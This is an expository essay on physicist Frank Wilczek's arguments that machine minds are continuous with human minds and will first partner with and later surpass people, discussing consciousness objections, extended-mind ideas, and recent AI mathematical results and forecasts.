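# Frank Wilczek on AI as partner and successor to human minds

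## Who Wilczek is, and why he thinks human and machine minds are the same kind of thing

Frank Wilczek (born 1951) is an American theoretical physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics with David Gross and David Politzer for the discovery of asymptotic freedom, which means that the force binding quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, grows weaker as the quarks come closer together. Wilczek was a graduate student when he and Gross worked this out in 1973. He also named the axion, a hypothetical particle that may account for dark matter. Since at least 2006 he has argued that machine minds will extend human minds and in time surpass them, and that the outlook is good if people take care. He is not an AI researcher, and he has presented his views in short essays, columns, talks and interviews.

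Wilczek was interested in minds before he became a physicist. As a student in Chicago he "flirted with brain science", he recalls in *Frank Wilczek*, his autobiographical note for the Nobel Prize, but he decided that its central questions were not ready for mathematics and that he lacked the patience for laboratory work. He then went to Princeton as a mathematician and drifted for two years through seminars in physics, biology and philosophy. He told Charitos in *Frank Wilczek in Conversation*, an undated interview for a CERN newsletter, that he wanted "to understand the mind at a scientific level". Gross's course on quantum field theory drew him into physics instead. He has published his thoughts on AI mainly in newspapers and through Edge, the website of the literary agent John Brockman. His own list of columns begins with the *Wall Street Journal* in July 2015 and moves to the *South China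 Morning Post* on 30 October 2024. His first two pieces for the *Post* were about artificial minds.

### The argument of "The Unity of Intelligence"

The fullest statement of his view is Wilczek's essay *The Unity of Intelligence*, which appeared in *Possible Minds*, a collection on AI that Brockman edited in 2019. Wilczek starts from three questions that people keep debating without getting anywhere: can an artificial intelligence be conscious, can it be creative, and can it be evil? He thinks it would be very surprising if the answer to any of them were no. Wilczek sums up his reasons in four steps, which come to this:

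1. The human mind emerges from matter.
2. Matter is as physics describes it.
3. So the mind emerges from physical processes that people understand and can reproduce.
4. So natural intelligence is a special case of artificial intelligence.

Wilczek's argument starts with a claim by Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. Crick's 1994 book *The Astonishing Hypothesis* took its title from the claim that mind is nothing more than the behaviour of nerve cells and their molecules. Wilczek had already built on this claim in *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence* (2015), four years before the essay. If Crick is right, he wrote, then "all intelligence is machine intelligence", and the natural and artificial kinds differ only in how they are made. He headed that observation "We are They", but acknowledged that this difference was substantial. Brains run vast numbers of noisy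 analog neurons at the same time, while most computers run much faster digital units one after another. Wilczek expected the contrast to fade as engineers built neural networks in silicon and people relied more on their devices (he already counted his laptop as part of himself).

Wilczek offers two lines of evidence that Crick is right, one of which is the record of neuroscience. Researchers explain minds by explaining brains, and brains by tracing electrical and chemical signals, without allowing for anything beyond physics. Wilczek writes that in thousands of experiments this strategy has never failed. On its own, this is weaker evidence than it sounds. People who look only for physical causes will find only physical causes, and Wilczek grants that much about brains and minds is still unexplained, which leaves room for a small non-physical influence.

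The other argument comes from his own field and is the more original of the two. Physicists who look for very faint effects have to shield their apparatus from stray electric and magnetic fields and compensate for passing cars and tiny earthquakes. They often work in high vacuum at extremely low temperatures. Yet they have never had to correct for what people nearby were thinking. Their evidence is credible because they were looking for every source of noise and had no stake in the philosophy of mind. But it most directly rules out a mind that acts on matter at a distance. A dualist, who holds that mind is something over and above matter, could reply that the mind acts only on neurons.

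Wilczek's second step closes most of that gap. In *Ecology of Intelligence*, a talk at Edge in July 2019, Wilczek (2019) argued that for practical engineering purposes physicists know the fundamental laws as well as anyone ever will. They have tested those laws under conditions far more extreme than those inside a skull, where everything is "mild". A force that acted only on neurons would therefore be a large new effect in ordinary warm matter that sensitive instruments had missed for decades. Wilczek concedes that such a force could exist, since his first two steps are hypotheses, but he thinks it would be more surprising than the conclusion it was meant to block.

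A stranger objection to the second step draws on quantum mechanics. An online critique of Wilczek's 2021 book, *Fundamentals, Ten Keys to Reality*, complains that he passes over the Copenhagen interpretation, on which unobserved things have no definite properties. If observing requires a mind, then mind comes before matter and Wilczek has the order backwards. But in ordinary laboratory practice a detector counts as an observer even when nobody is watching it, and most physicists see no special role for consciousness in measurement.

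Wilczek says that even fifty years ago, this view would have been a leap of faith. Since then, biologists have explained metabolism, heredity and much of perception in terms of molecules. Physicists have found that large collections of simple units can do things that no single unit does, as in lasers and superconductors. This trend could stop short of explaining the mind, but the burden of proof is now on those who expect it to.

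The third step is less secure than the first two, although it looks like a simple deduction, because "understand" can mean two things. Physicists understand the laws that every molecule in a brain obeys, but nobody understands how those molecules produce a thought. Wilczek told Jenkins (2021), in *How to Enjoy Reality*, in January 2021 that science does not yet know the molecular basis of mind in the way it knows that of heredity. The argument depends only on understanding the laws. If they are complete, then copying the physical processes copies whatever they produce, whether or not the copier knows why. But the argument is about what is possible in principle, not what engineers can do. When Brockman asked about replicating a brain in 2019, Wilczek called it a thought experiment and "not practical at all". The physicist Neil Gershenfeld objected that laboratories were close to mapping mouse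 brains down to the single synapse. Wilczek answered that such maps were still very far from a working brain, or even a working piece of one.

The fourth step, which Wilczek calls the "astonishing corollary", sounds odd because nobody built human beings. He seems to mean that the range of possible artificial minds covers everything a brain can do and much more, so the human mind is one design among many. The 2015 wording, that all intelligence is machine intelligence, makes the same claim less paradoxically.

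### Creativity, and a program's style of chess

The three answers follow from this. Humans are conscious, creative and sometimes evil, and they are made of matter, so matter arranged by engineers could be all of those things too. Wilczek applies the rule without exceptions. When Brockman asked in 2019 whether an AI could know which questions it ought to be asking, Wilczek said "Definitely, yes", because anything humans can do, an engineered thing could do.

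Wilczek's example of machine creativity is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind that learned chess from little more than the rules, by playing against itself a very large number of times. Talking to Jenkins in 2021, he described its style as "swashbuckling": it takes risks and makes sacrifices, and people would credit a human who played like that with a terrific imagination. DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo still mixed learning with more traditional methods. Antikythera's *Other Minds* recounts how its successors dropped the remaining handcrafted rules of thumb and played better as a result. So AlphaZero developed its daring style through learning, without anyone teaching it to play that way.

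Wilczek told Jenkins that because AlphaZero only plays chess, it is not plausible to say that it has imagination in the human sense, but he took it as an indication of things to come. In the later interview with Charitos, from the ChatGPT years, he said the real milestone would be an AI that invents the game of chess. He saw only "faint hints" of that so far, but said he did not think the present limits were inherent.

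Both remarks judge creativity by what a system produces, which seems about right. If a program reliably produces new and good ideas, any remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "creative". Consciousness is harder to judge this way, because people who ask whether a system is conscious aren't asking about what it produces.

### Would the copy feel anything?

Wilczek's key claim is that an artificial duplicate of a brain, connected to senses and muscles, would reproduce natural intelligence so fully that "nothing observable would be missing". In his view, an observer would have exactly as much reason to call the artefact conscious as to call another person conscious. Three thinkers give reasons to doubt that this settles the matter, but they disagree about where the argument goes wrong.

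The philosopher John Searle would object to Wilczek's supposition that engineers "duplicate, or accurately simulate" the processes in a brain, because it treats duplication and simulation as equivalent. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle saw no more reason to expect understanding from a simulated brain than to expect a simulated rainstorm to make anyone wet. His best-known example is a man locked in a room who answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and so passes for a Chinese speaker without understanding the language. Searle thought that connecting the system to cameras and limbs would not produce understanding, since the camera would only give the man more symbols to manipulate. He thought the same of copying the brain in detail. He imagined the man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes laid out like a Chinese speaker's synapses, and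 concluded that this system would not understand Chinese either.

A defender of Wilczek can answer that simulating some things produces the real thing. A simulated calculator gives real sums, although simulated rain gets nothing wet. If thinking is more like adding than like raining, then a good enough simulation of thinking is thinking. In that case, the fact that the man in the Chinese room understands nothing is no better evidence against machine understanding than the fact that a single neuron understands nothing is against human understanding. This reply is reasonable for intelligence, but it is disputed whether it also works for experiences such as pain or the taste of coffee.

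Searle's objection still leaves room for part of Wilczek's view. Searle thought that brains are biological machines, and he accepted that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain would have a mind. He therefore agreed that something artificial could be conscious, but denied that running the right program is enough. Wilczek's premises give good support to the idea that something artificial could be conscious, but much less to the idea that the right program is enough. Most of the practical interest lies in the second idea, because companies build programs that run on chips.

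David Chalmers, another philosopher, raises a problem with a different word, "observable". In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), he argued that one can explain every function a brain performs, such as telling colours apart or reporting its own states, and still not know why any of it comes with experience. He called this the hard problem. Wilczek's evidence that neuroscientists never need consciousness as an extra cause shows that physical causes are enough to explain behaviour, but one would equally expect this if experience accompanied those causes and had no effect. The same is true of his evidence from physicists' shielding.

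Wilczek answers by comparing the machine with other people. Nobody observes anyone else's experience, yet hardly anyone doubts that other people have it, and he asks that we treat the machine the same way. This argument is very strong for an exact duplicate but weaker for a simulation, because people do not judge each other by behaviour alone. Each person knows from their own experience that they are conscious, and sees that other people have the same kind of body and history, which a chip that behaves like a person does not.

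His best reply comes, a little surprisingly, from Chalmers. In the same 1995 paper, Chalmers held that any system with the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious brain would have the same experiences, whatever it was made of. If surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with chips that did the same job, the person's behaviour would never change, so they would never report a difference. It would be bizarre if their experience faded or abruptly vanished while they went on sincerely describing it, so it probably stays. If that is right, Wilczek's conclusion can stand even if the hard problem is as hard as Chalmers says, because we can expect consciousness in the right kind of machine without being able to explain it.

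The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that such chips could exist. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) and *The Mythology of Conscious AI* (2026), he argues that consciousness may depend on being alive. A brain, unlike a computer, has no software that can be cleanly separated from its hardware and run elsewhere. Its cells also keep themselves alive, and on Seth's account much of what a brain does, including what it feels, helps regulate a living body. A chip that only passed on a neuron's signals would leave out these functions, and a complete replacement might have to be a living cell. Seth is scornful of dreams of uploading minds to computers, and the Velcro City blog post *empty dreams, delivering not posthuman paradise but silicon oblivion* quotes him calling them "a regression to the Cartesian soul". He is more tentative about whether consciousness depends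 on life, which he presents as a serious possibility that he cannot prove.

Wilczek met an early version of this argument at his 2019 talk, when the art historian Caroline Jones suggested from the floor that "the meat" is a big part of what makes a mind. Wilczek replied that an intelligence that learns from the world would want some kind of receptive apparatus, perhaps a skin, but that whether it was flesh or plastic was "very negotiable". This is a fine answer about intelligence, but it doesn't address Seth's point, which is about metabolism rather than the shape of the body. The better answer is that life is physical too. Wilczek lists metabolism among the former mysteries that biologists have explained from the molecules up, and if consciousness needs a system that maintains itself, engineers could in principle build one. Seth allows that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible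 as machines become more lifelike.

If Seth is right, the four steps still show that some possible artefact could be conscious, but they give no reason to think that a digital computer could be. Nobody has an experiment that would decide between Seth and Chalmers.

### An epiphenomenon, but no illusion

Wilczek's remarks on consciousness seem at first to conflict. When the novelist Ian McEwan asked him in 2019 about the chances of making a self-conscious machine, Wilczek said that most physicists regard consciousness as an epiphenomenon, and that, "with all apologies", he did not think of it as a central problem. A year and a half later, Jenkins asked how he resisted the idea that consciousness is merely an illusion. Wilczek replied with some heat that he has consciousness, and that being told it is an illusion is like being told that his left hand is one.

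In philosophy, an epiphenomenon is a by-product that has causes but no effects, like the smoke from a steam engine. Smoke is real, so strictly, consciousness could be an epiphenomenon and real too. But this definition would not help Wilczek. If consciousness has no effects, it does not cause him to say that he is conscious, and no experiment could detect where it is present or absent.

He probably means something looser. In an interview with *Nautilus* when he was 64, in 2015 or 2016, he called the particles that physicists observe "a kind of epiphenomena" on top of the structure of empty space. He has spent his life studying those particles and does not think they are unreal or without effects, so he seems to use the word to mean "something that emerges from a deeper layer". This reading also fits the principle of complementarity he explained to Jenkins, that two very different descriptions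 of one thing can both be valid because they answer different questions.

Even so, Wilczek's emphasis did change. He told *Nautilus* that science was "maybe 90 percent of the way" to explaining how the mental world comes out of material stuff. He based this on the fact that strings of ones and zeros could now play chess and hold simple conversations. Those are functions, the part that Chalmers calls easy. By 2021 he was telling Jenkins that "there's no place in the equations where you see consciousness", and that the emergence of mind from matter was among the most challenging frontiers of science. He still expected an explanation in terms of molecules, but he also said he wanted to find himself in the equations. He had therefore accepted that something was left to find, which is hard to reconcile with his brisk dismissal in 2019.

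### The third yes

The question of evil gets the least discussion of the three, and answering it takes the fewest assumptions. If we judge by deeds, a machine that deceives and kills does evil whether or not it feels anything, so the dispute about experience has little bearing on the answer. Wilczek answers all three questions the same way. He argues that evil is an obvious feature of human intelligence and therefore a possible feature of artificial intelligence.

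His argument therefore doesn't address what most people would like to know about machine minds, such as how likely they are to be kind or cruel. Human brains, the one proven case of matter that thinks, have produced both saints and torturers under the same laws of physics, and an engineer could not use the four steps to predict which of them a given design will resemble. Being the same kind of thing as human minds would not necessarily make machine minds friendly to people, since humans fight wars with each other. Someone could accept every step, including consciousness in silicon, and conclude either that people should build such minds as fast as possible or that they should never build them.

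## AI as partner: extended minds and a long coexistence

Wilczek mostly expects human and machine minds to work together for the next several decades. He describes three forms of this partnership, which he tends not to distinguish. In the mildest, a person uses a device such as a phone to do some of their remembering or calculating. In a closer form, the device merges with the person's senses or sense of self. In some of his texts, the partner is a separate machine mind that works alongside people, as a colleague or servant would. Evidence for one form is weak evidence for the others, since someone who is better off with a phone may not be better off with a colleague much cleverer than they are.

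### Watches, phones and a laptop

Wilczek (2006), in *A New Perspective on the Future of Human Evolution*, argued that the "man-machine hybrid" was already commonplace, though he admitted it might sound exotic or even perverse. Humans have no accurate sense of time and no absolute sense of place. They cannot communicate quickly over long distances or accurately record what they see and hear. So they wear watches and carry GPS receivers, mobile phones and digital cameras. He noted that only the watch had been common ten years earlier.

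The 2006 devices all compensate for weak senses, weak memory or a short reach, and none of them does much thinking. By 2015 Wilczek went further, writing that his laptop held visual and narrative memories for him, served as a "sensory portal" to the outside world, and was a big part of his "mathematical digestive system". Mathematics is a large part of how a theoretical physicist thinks, so he was counting a machine as part of his thinking.

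Wilczek also wrote about the theme for newspaper readers. His list of his *Wall Street Journal* columns includes "Offloading will liberate our minds" (February 2017) and "We Are All Cyborgs" (October 2021). Offloading means handing a mental task to something outside the head. Editors usually write headlines, but "We Are All Cyborgs" fits his 2006 claim that hybrids are commonplace. The 2017 headline adds an idea missing from the 2006 passage, that handing over tasks frees the mind for something better.

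Is a laptop literally part of its owner's mind? The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed a test in "The Extended Mind" (1998). They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while his friend Inga simply remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks. Their general principle was that if something outside the head does a job that we would call thinking if it happened inside the head, then it is part of the thinking. They pointed to several features of Otto's case:

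- He always has the notebook with him and rarely acts without consulting it.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He trusts what he reads automatically.
- He consciously accepted each entry at some point in the past (they were less sure that this one was necessary).

The notes and photographs on Wilczek's laptop do well on this test, but a web page he has never seen does badly, because he would want to check it. Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject the test altogether. They replied that a mind can depend closely on an object without the object being part of it, which seems a fair point about Otto. Wilczek doesn't need to win this argument, because his practical claim is only the undisputed one that a person with the device can do things that the person alone cannot.

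The answer matters more when someone takes the device away. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, then stealing it is more like injuring him than robbing him. Otto owns his notebook, but many of the tools people now think with run on software that a company can alter or withdraw.

### New senses and distant hands

In 2006 Wilczek expected "more seamless integration" of people and machines, and remarked that much of the leading research was military. Wilczek (2015) gave a fuller picture in *Physics in 100 Years*, pointing out how much human senses miss. The eye sorts light's continuous range of frequencies into three crude bins and ignores polarization, the direction in which the light wave vibrates. The ear does better because it can pick out the separate notes in a chord. Wilczek suggested that electronics could detect what the eye misses and translate it into signals the existing senses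 can handle, a fairly modest proposal because it needs no surgery.

He also predicted, more boldly, that once people routinely use very capable remote sensors and mechanical limbs, their sense of identity will expand beyond their bodies. He thought this would be important for spreading human culture beyond Earth, because human bodies are so badly suited to space. He recognized that the speed of light would delay signals, but he expected people to get used to the delays.

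Getting used to them may not be enough. A signal takes at least three minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so if a robot on Mars began to drop a tool, a person on Earth could not make it react for at least six minutes. Over long distances, at least, a robot meant to extend a person's mind would have to act on its own judgement, which would make it more like a partner than a limb.

Wilczek gave these predictions a hundred years to come true, so they are still hard to test. In his 2019 talk at Edge, he called the enhancements that smartphones provide "relatively trivial". He expected children who use such devices from the start to be cyborgs all their lives and to think differently from today's adults, but he did not say whether they would think better.

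### The ecology of intelligence

In the same talk, Wilczek gave his main account of separate machine minds. He predicted that enhanced humans, autonomous machines and intelligent networks would live side by side for decades in what he called an ecology of intelligence. That is very short for biological evolution, but long enough for political and economic institutions to adapt. The different kinds of mind would change by dealing with one another, which he called coevolution, and he hoped that morality would develop in the same way. All this depends on his forecast that machines would take decades, if not centuries, to overtake people, and there will be less time to adapt if they do so sooner.

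He objected to two common ways of talking about AI. The first is "us versus them". People make these machines and will deal with them intimately, he said, so the machines will be part of society. He had made a similar point in 2015, when he wrote that AI is the product of a particular human culture and reflects its values, rather than an alien invasion. The second is to talk as if AI were one thing. Natural intelligence exists in all kinds of animals and perhaps even in the immune system, and artificial intelligence is just as varied. A machine soldier and a machine servant would have very different minds.

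His second objection is stronger, and it makes the first less reassuring. If AI is many things, some of it may get on well with people and some may not. Belonging to a society does not rule out conflict either, since most murderers and tyrants belonged to one. Real ecologies contain predators and parasites, and newly arrived species sometimes wipe out older ones.

Wilczek has a good reason to doubt that conflicts would pit humans against machines. He expects much of the demand for AI to come from armies and from people who want an edge over others. If so, the most likely conflicts are between groups of humans, with machines on both sides.

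The audience wondered what living with such machines would be like. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said he had never persuaded anyone to build a three-armed robot, because people found the idea too "icky". The psychologist Alison Gopnik mentioned new studies in which children did not share adults' unease about machines that look almost human. Wilczek thought that much of the unease came from not knowing what to expect, and that acceptance might follow once people got past it. Brooks also expected that within ten to twenty years home robots, mostly for the care of old people, would have senses that humans lack. They might use Wi-Fi signals to detect breathing, or leftover heat to see where someone had been sitting on the couch. The computer designer Danny Hillis asked whether humans wouldn't have new senses by then too. Brooks doubted it would happen so soon. A delay would be a problem for the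 ecology, because enhanced humans can keep up with their machine partners only if the enhancements arrive in time.

### Working with ChatGPT every day

Wilczek gave his most personal account of working with AI in an interview with Charitos. CERN (2025) published it in the September–December issue of its newsletter, three years after ChatGPT appeared. Wilczek said that he made a point of working with ChatGPT every day and that it had changed his life. Writing had become "a much less lonely activity", because he could test ideas on it and explore where they led. He said he also moved between disciplines more efficiently. He felt smarter, which he attributed to better memory, quicker access to the literature and the chance to get several perspectives almost at once. He acknowledged that people could abuse the technology, but considered it very positive overall.

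This account mixes two forms of partnership. One is better memory, which Otto gets from his notebook. The other is relief from loneliness, which a notebook doesn't provide, so in that respect Wilczek was treating ChatGPT as company. He also said that it doesn't notice its own mistakes and needs people to point them out. Someone who has to watch for mistakes can't trust the answers automatically, so ChatGPT does badly on Clark and Chalmers's test and is more like a well-read but careless colleague than a notebook.

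This is only Wilczek's impression, and he could feel smarter without being smarter. He was also unusually well placed to benefit, because he had done physics for more than fifty years, mostly without such help, and could often tell when an answer was wrong.

### Does offloading strengthen the person?

The Wall Street Journal's *Automation Makes Us Dumb* contradicts the headline on Wilczek's 2017 column in the same newspaper, warning that human intelligence is withering as people rely on artificial intelligence. Both can be right, because tools affect their users differently. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* (2019) points out that people can internalize some tools, such as maps and Arabic numerals, and think new thoughts with them, while other tools do not leave their users stronger. The complexity scientist David Krakauer calls the first kind complementary and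 the second competitive. An experienced abacus user can often calculate by picturing an abacus, but someone who relies on a calculator is usually worse off without it. When Wilczek told Charitos that people have extended their minds with tools for millennia, he gave "abaci, calculators, computers" as examples without distinguishing between the two kinds.

A student can ask AI to explain a problem or to solve it, and Wilczek's view of learning suggests that the difference matters. In the 2019 talk he said that people learn mainly by acting on the world and getting feedback, which strengthens some connections in the brain and prunes others. "Learning by doing should not be underestimated", he said, and his January 2017 column was called "The power of learning by doing". If he is right, a student who lets a machine write an essay misses the practice of writing it. Offloading should then do little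 harm to people who already have the skill or will never need it, and a good deal to people who are still acquiring it. The children whom Wilczek expects to be cyborgs from the beginning would therefore be most at risk.

### When the machine has the ideas

In late 2025 Wilczek still saw a clear role for the human partner. He said ChatGPT lacked curiosity and would not surprise him with its own questions, so a person had to ask the questions and catch the errors. A year later, a result in computer science tested this division of labour.

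The problem was to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. An ideal method would take time proportional to the number of links, since it has to look at each one at least once. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois list the closest results. In 1995 Karger, Klein and Tarjan reached this linear time with a method that makes random choices. The fastest known method without randomness, which Chazelle published in 2000, is slower by a factor that grows so slowly it makes almost no difference in practice. In 2002 Pettie and Ramachandran found a method that was provably as fast as possible, although nobody knew how fast that was.

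In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), settling the question of whether such an algorithm exists. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), relays their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

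This was still a partnership, and part of Wilczek's description still held, since people had posed the problem decades earlier and people checked the answer. But the machine supplied the ideas, which mathematicians usually prize most. People's simplifying and clarifying also mattered, because the practical speedup is tiny and the result is valuable mainly for helping people understand the problem better.

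Even checking may not remain a human job for long. Seven weeks earlier, Aaronson (2026) had described in *The Mathocalypse* OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof-checking program Lean had confirmed this result and some of the others before people understood them. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for many years, texted him that this one read like the work of someone on psychedelics, and people still had to work out what it meant.

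Krakauer and Christopher Kempes take the hopeful side in *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), which has a subheading saying that scientists have more to do than ever. Chess is a less encouraging precedent. Garry Kasparov has described a 2005 tournament in which two amateurs with ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs were better at working with their machines. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing to their play.

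Wilczek's premises suggest that a partnership in which both sides contribute is temporary. He told Charitos that the machine's lack of curiosity and its failure to notice mistakes "aren't fundamental", and he has long held that an engineered mind could do anything a human can. If so, machines could eventually make every contribution that people now make. In 2006 he called present-day humanity a transitional stage, like archaeopteryx, an early bird that could fly but not very well.

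Devices that help one person think could last much longer, because their value does not depend on the person being better than the machine at anything. People who want to understand a proof will still have to do some of the thinking themselves, however well the machine explains it.

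## AI as successor: what will surpass the brain, and when

Wilczek began his 2006 essay with archaeopteryx, then forecast that "Within a century, the most capable information processors will not be human brains". The comparison leaves the fate of humans unclear, because archaeopteryx died out and palaeontologists doubt that any living bird descends from it. Machines could surpass humans in capability, descend from them if people design machines or gradually turn into them, or replace them in their work or their place in the world. These don't have to happen together. A machine can take someone's job by being cheaper rather than better, and chess programs surpassed grandmasters without ending human chess.

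Wilczek says plainly that machines will surpass humans. He also expects the new minds to descend from humans in a loose sense. He calls them "our evolutionary successors" and thinks they will be heavily modified humans or, more likely, species that people design from scratch. In a 2016 version of "Physics in 100 Years" for *Physics Today*, he compared writing algorithms to teaching very clever but literal-minded students, and predicted that within a hundred years these students would become "the colleagues and ultimately the successors of their human teachers". So he expects machines to take over theoretical physics, his own profession, but he does not predict that humans will die out.

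### Why not just better humans?

Wilczek did expect better humans. In 2006 he pointed out that natural selection is slow because each generation yields only a few bits of information (how many offspring survived, and with which genes), and accidents obscure most of it. Parents using genetic screening could get results much faster, and he expected them to aim for health, long life and intelligence. Bigger brains might be simple to produce once biologists found the mechanism, since the difficulty of childbirth was probably the main limit on brain size. He wrote that future humans would all have perfect pitch and might be "effectively immortal".

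He thought machines would overtake even these people, because evolution fixed some features of life on Earth early on and selecting among embryos cannot undo them. One is the human body's need for air, water, gravity and a narrow range of temperatures, conditions that nearly all of the universe lacks. This is a good reason to think that most explorers of space will not have human bodies, but not that they will be cleverer than humans, because a robot does not need to be intelligent to do without air.

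It is also unclear whether such explorers would be successors. In 2015 Wilczek expected a "web of intelligence" to spread beyond Earth much sooner than settlers would. If people's sense of identity expands to include distant machines, as he predicted, the explorers would be extensions of people at home. But a signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so a probe there would have to rely on its own judgement far more than a robot on Mars would.

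Wilczek's second reason is that brains run on moving ions and chemical signals, which are much slower and bulkier than modern electronics. His third is the quantum computer, which in 2006 he described as purely theoretical. Such a machine relies on entanglement, a link between particles that means they can't be fully described separately. He thought quantum minds would be very powerful but "profoundly alien", because even physicists with Nobel Prizes find entanglement hard to understand. In 2015 he added that a quantum mind might experience contradictory states at once, explore different scenarios in parallel and revisit its past by running its computation backwards.

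These possibilities are less useful than they sound. A quantum computer can work on many cases at once, but measuring it gives only one outcome, and researchers have found large speed-ups only for particular kinds of problem. A mind that ran itself back to an earlier state would also erase its memories of everything since then, unless it had kept a record elsewhere. By 2019 Wilczek had become less enthusiastic about quantum computing as a route to the singularity, a sudden runaway growth of machine intelligence, and he told his audience that anyone waiting for it to bring one about was "misguided". The case for machines surpassing people therefore rests mostly on ordinary electronics.

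### Chips against neurons

Wilczek made his most detailed comparison in the 2019 talk at Edge. Machines lead in the top half of this table and brains in the bottom half.

| | Machines | Brains |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A transistor performs about 10 billion operations a second | A viewer can notice about 40 separate film frames a second |
| Errors | Digital signals are easy to correct | Neurons are noisy |
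| New abilities | Owners can plug in programs and senses, such as an ultraviolet camera | People mostly have to learn by practice |
| Upkeep | Machines need no feeding and do not die | Brains need constant care and die |
| Shape | Chips are essentially flat | Brains are compact and use all three dimensions |
| Damage | One fault can force a restart | Brains repair themselves and work around faults |
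| Links per unit | About a hundred | Thousands |
| Growth | Factories have to make every unit | Cells copy themselves |

Wilczek says the speed figures differ by a factor of at least a billion, but 10 billion divided by 40 is 250 million, which is still enormous. The bigger problem is that the figures measure different things. Ten billion is the rate of a single transistor, while 40 is the rate at which an entire visual system, with its billions of neurons, can tell one picture from the next.

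It would be fairer to compare a transistor with a neuron, which rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second. The transistor is faster by a factor of tens of millions. One could also compare whole systems. A large language model typically produces between a few dozen and a few hundred words a second, not so far from forty film frames a second. Each word takes many billions of operations, so most of the chips' speed goes into doing what a brain would do with many neurons at once.

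Wilczek thought that engineers already had clear ways to make chips more three-dimensional and more tolerant of faults. The last two rows of the table worried him more. A brain has tens of billions of neurons or more, which grew from cells that copied themselves, and he considered its lead in connections large enough to be a difference in kind. (In 2015 he had predicted self-reproducing machines within a hundred years.) He therefore told the audience in 2019 that "the engineering substrate just isn't there" for machines to surpass human intelligence soon. He expected the crossover to take "decades, if not centuries". When the physicist Seth Lloyd asked whether his main point was that it would happen, but slowly, he said yes.

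The argument has a gap, because a program does not need a wire for every connection. It can store the strength of each connection as a number in memory and work through them in turn. In GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described a year after the talk, many of the simulated neurons took input from more than twelve thousand others, although the chips had no such wiring. Moving these numbers in and out of memory uses a lot of electricity, whereas a human brain runs on about twenty watts. Wilczek's comparison therefore explains why machine intelligence uses so much electricity, but it gives no reason to think that such intelligence is decades away.

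He also said in 2019 that Moore's law, the steady fall in the size and price of transistors, had mattered to AI at least as much as clever algorithms. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he knows how much of that growth came from more computing power. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test better algorithms. Hardware matters, but AI could advance very quickly without the new kind that Wilczek was waiting for.

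### How close is the crossover?

Seven years after the talk, machines can do some things that no human had managed. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. When a globe spins, its axis stays in place. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every well-behaved transformation of a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space of the kind physicists use for quantum mechanics, similarly keeps some smaller flat part of the space in place. An internal Claude model constructed a transformation that doesn't. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the proof passed three independent checking programs. The audit also confirmed that the counterexample works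 in a Hilbert space, which matters because mathematicians already had counterexamples for the broader class of Banach spaces.

A result from September 2026 is closer to Wilczek's own work. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, a guest post for Anthropic, von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies with a problem from his former field, which Claude solved about a month later. The task was to calculate how particles scatter in a simpler, more symmetrical relative of the theory for which Wilczek won his Nobel Prize. Physicists make such calculations more precise by adding "loops", and each extra loop makes the work much harder. Von Hippel chose a long calculation over a problem that needed a new idea because nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone has found it. In 2016 Wilczek predicted that computers would become physicists' colleagues within a hundred years, and on this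 kind of work they did so in ten.

The leading AI models are much less impressive at office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six of them real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she did the study. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. Epoch is only one small organization, but the result is a reminder that a system can solve a famous problem in mathematics and still be unreliable at office work, which a person who could solve that problem would usually be able to learn.

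AI is also beginning to speed up its own development, the process that is supposed to produce a singularity. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports an independent finding by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders can't easily assess the finding because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Both organizations were also very unsure how to interpret the finding. A doubling is far from runaway acceleration, but Wilczek's forecast implied that even this much was unlikely by 2026.

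Some people who run AI laboratories now expect the remaining gaps to close within a few years. Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said in November 2026 that there was a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. He means a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. In 2011, he had already given 2028 as his middle estimate for human-level AI. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

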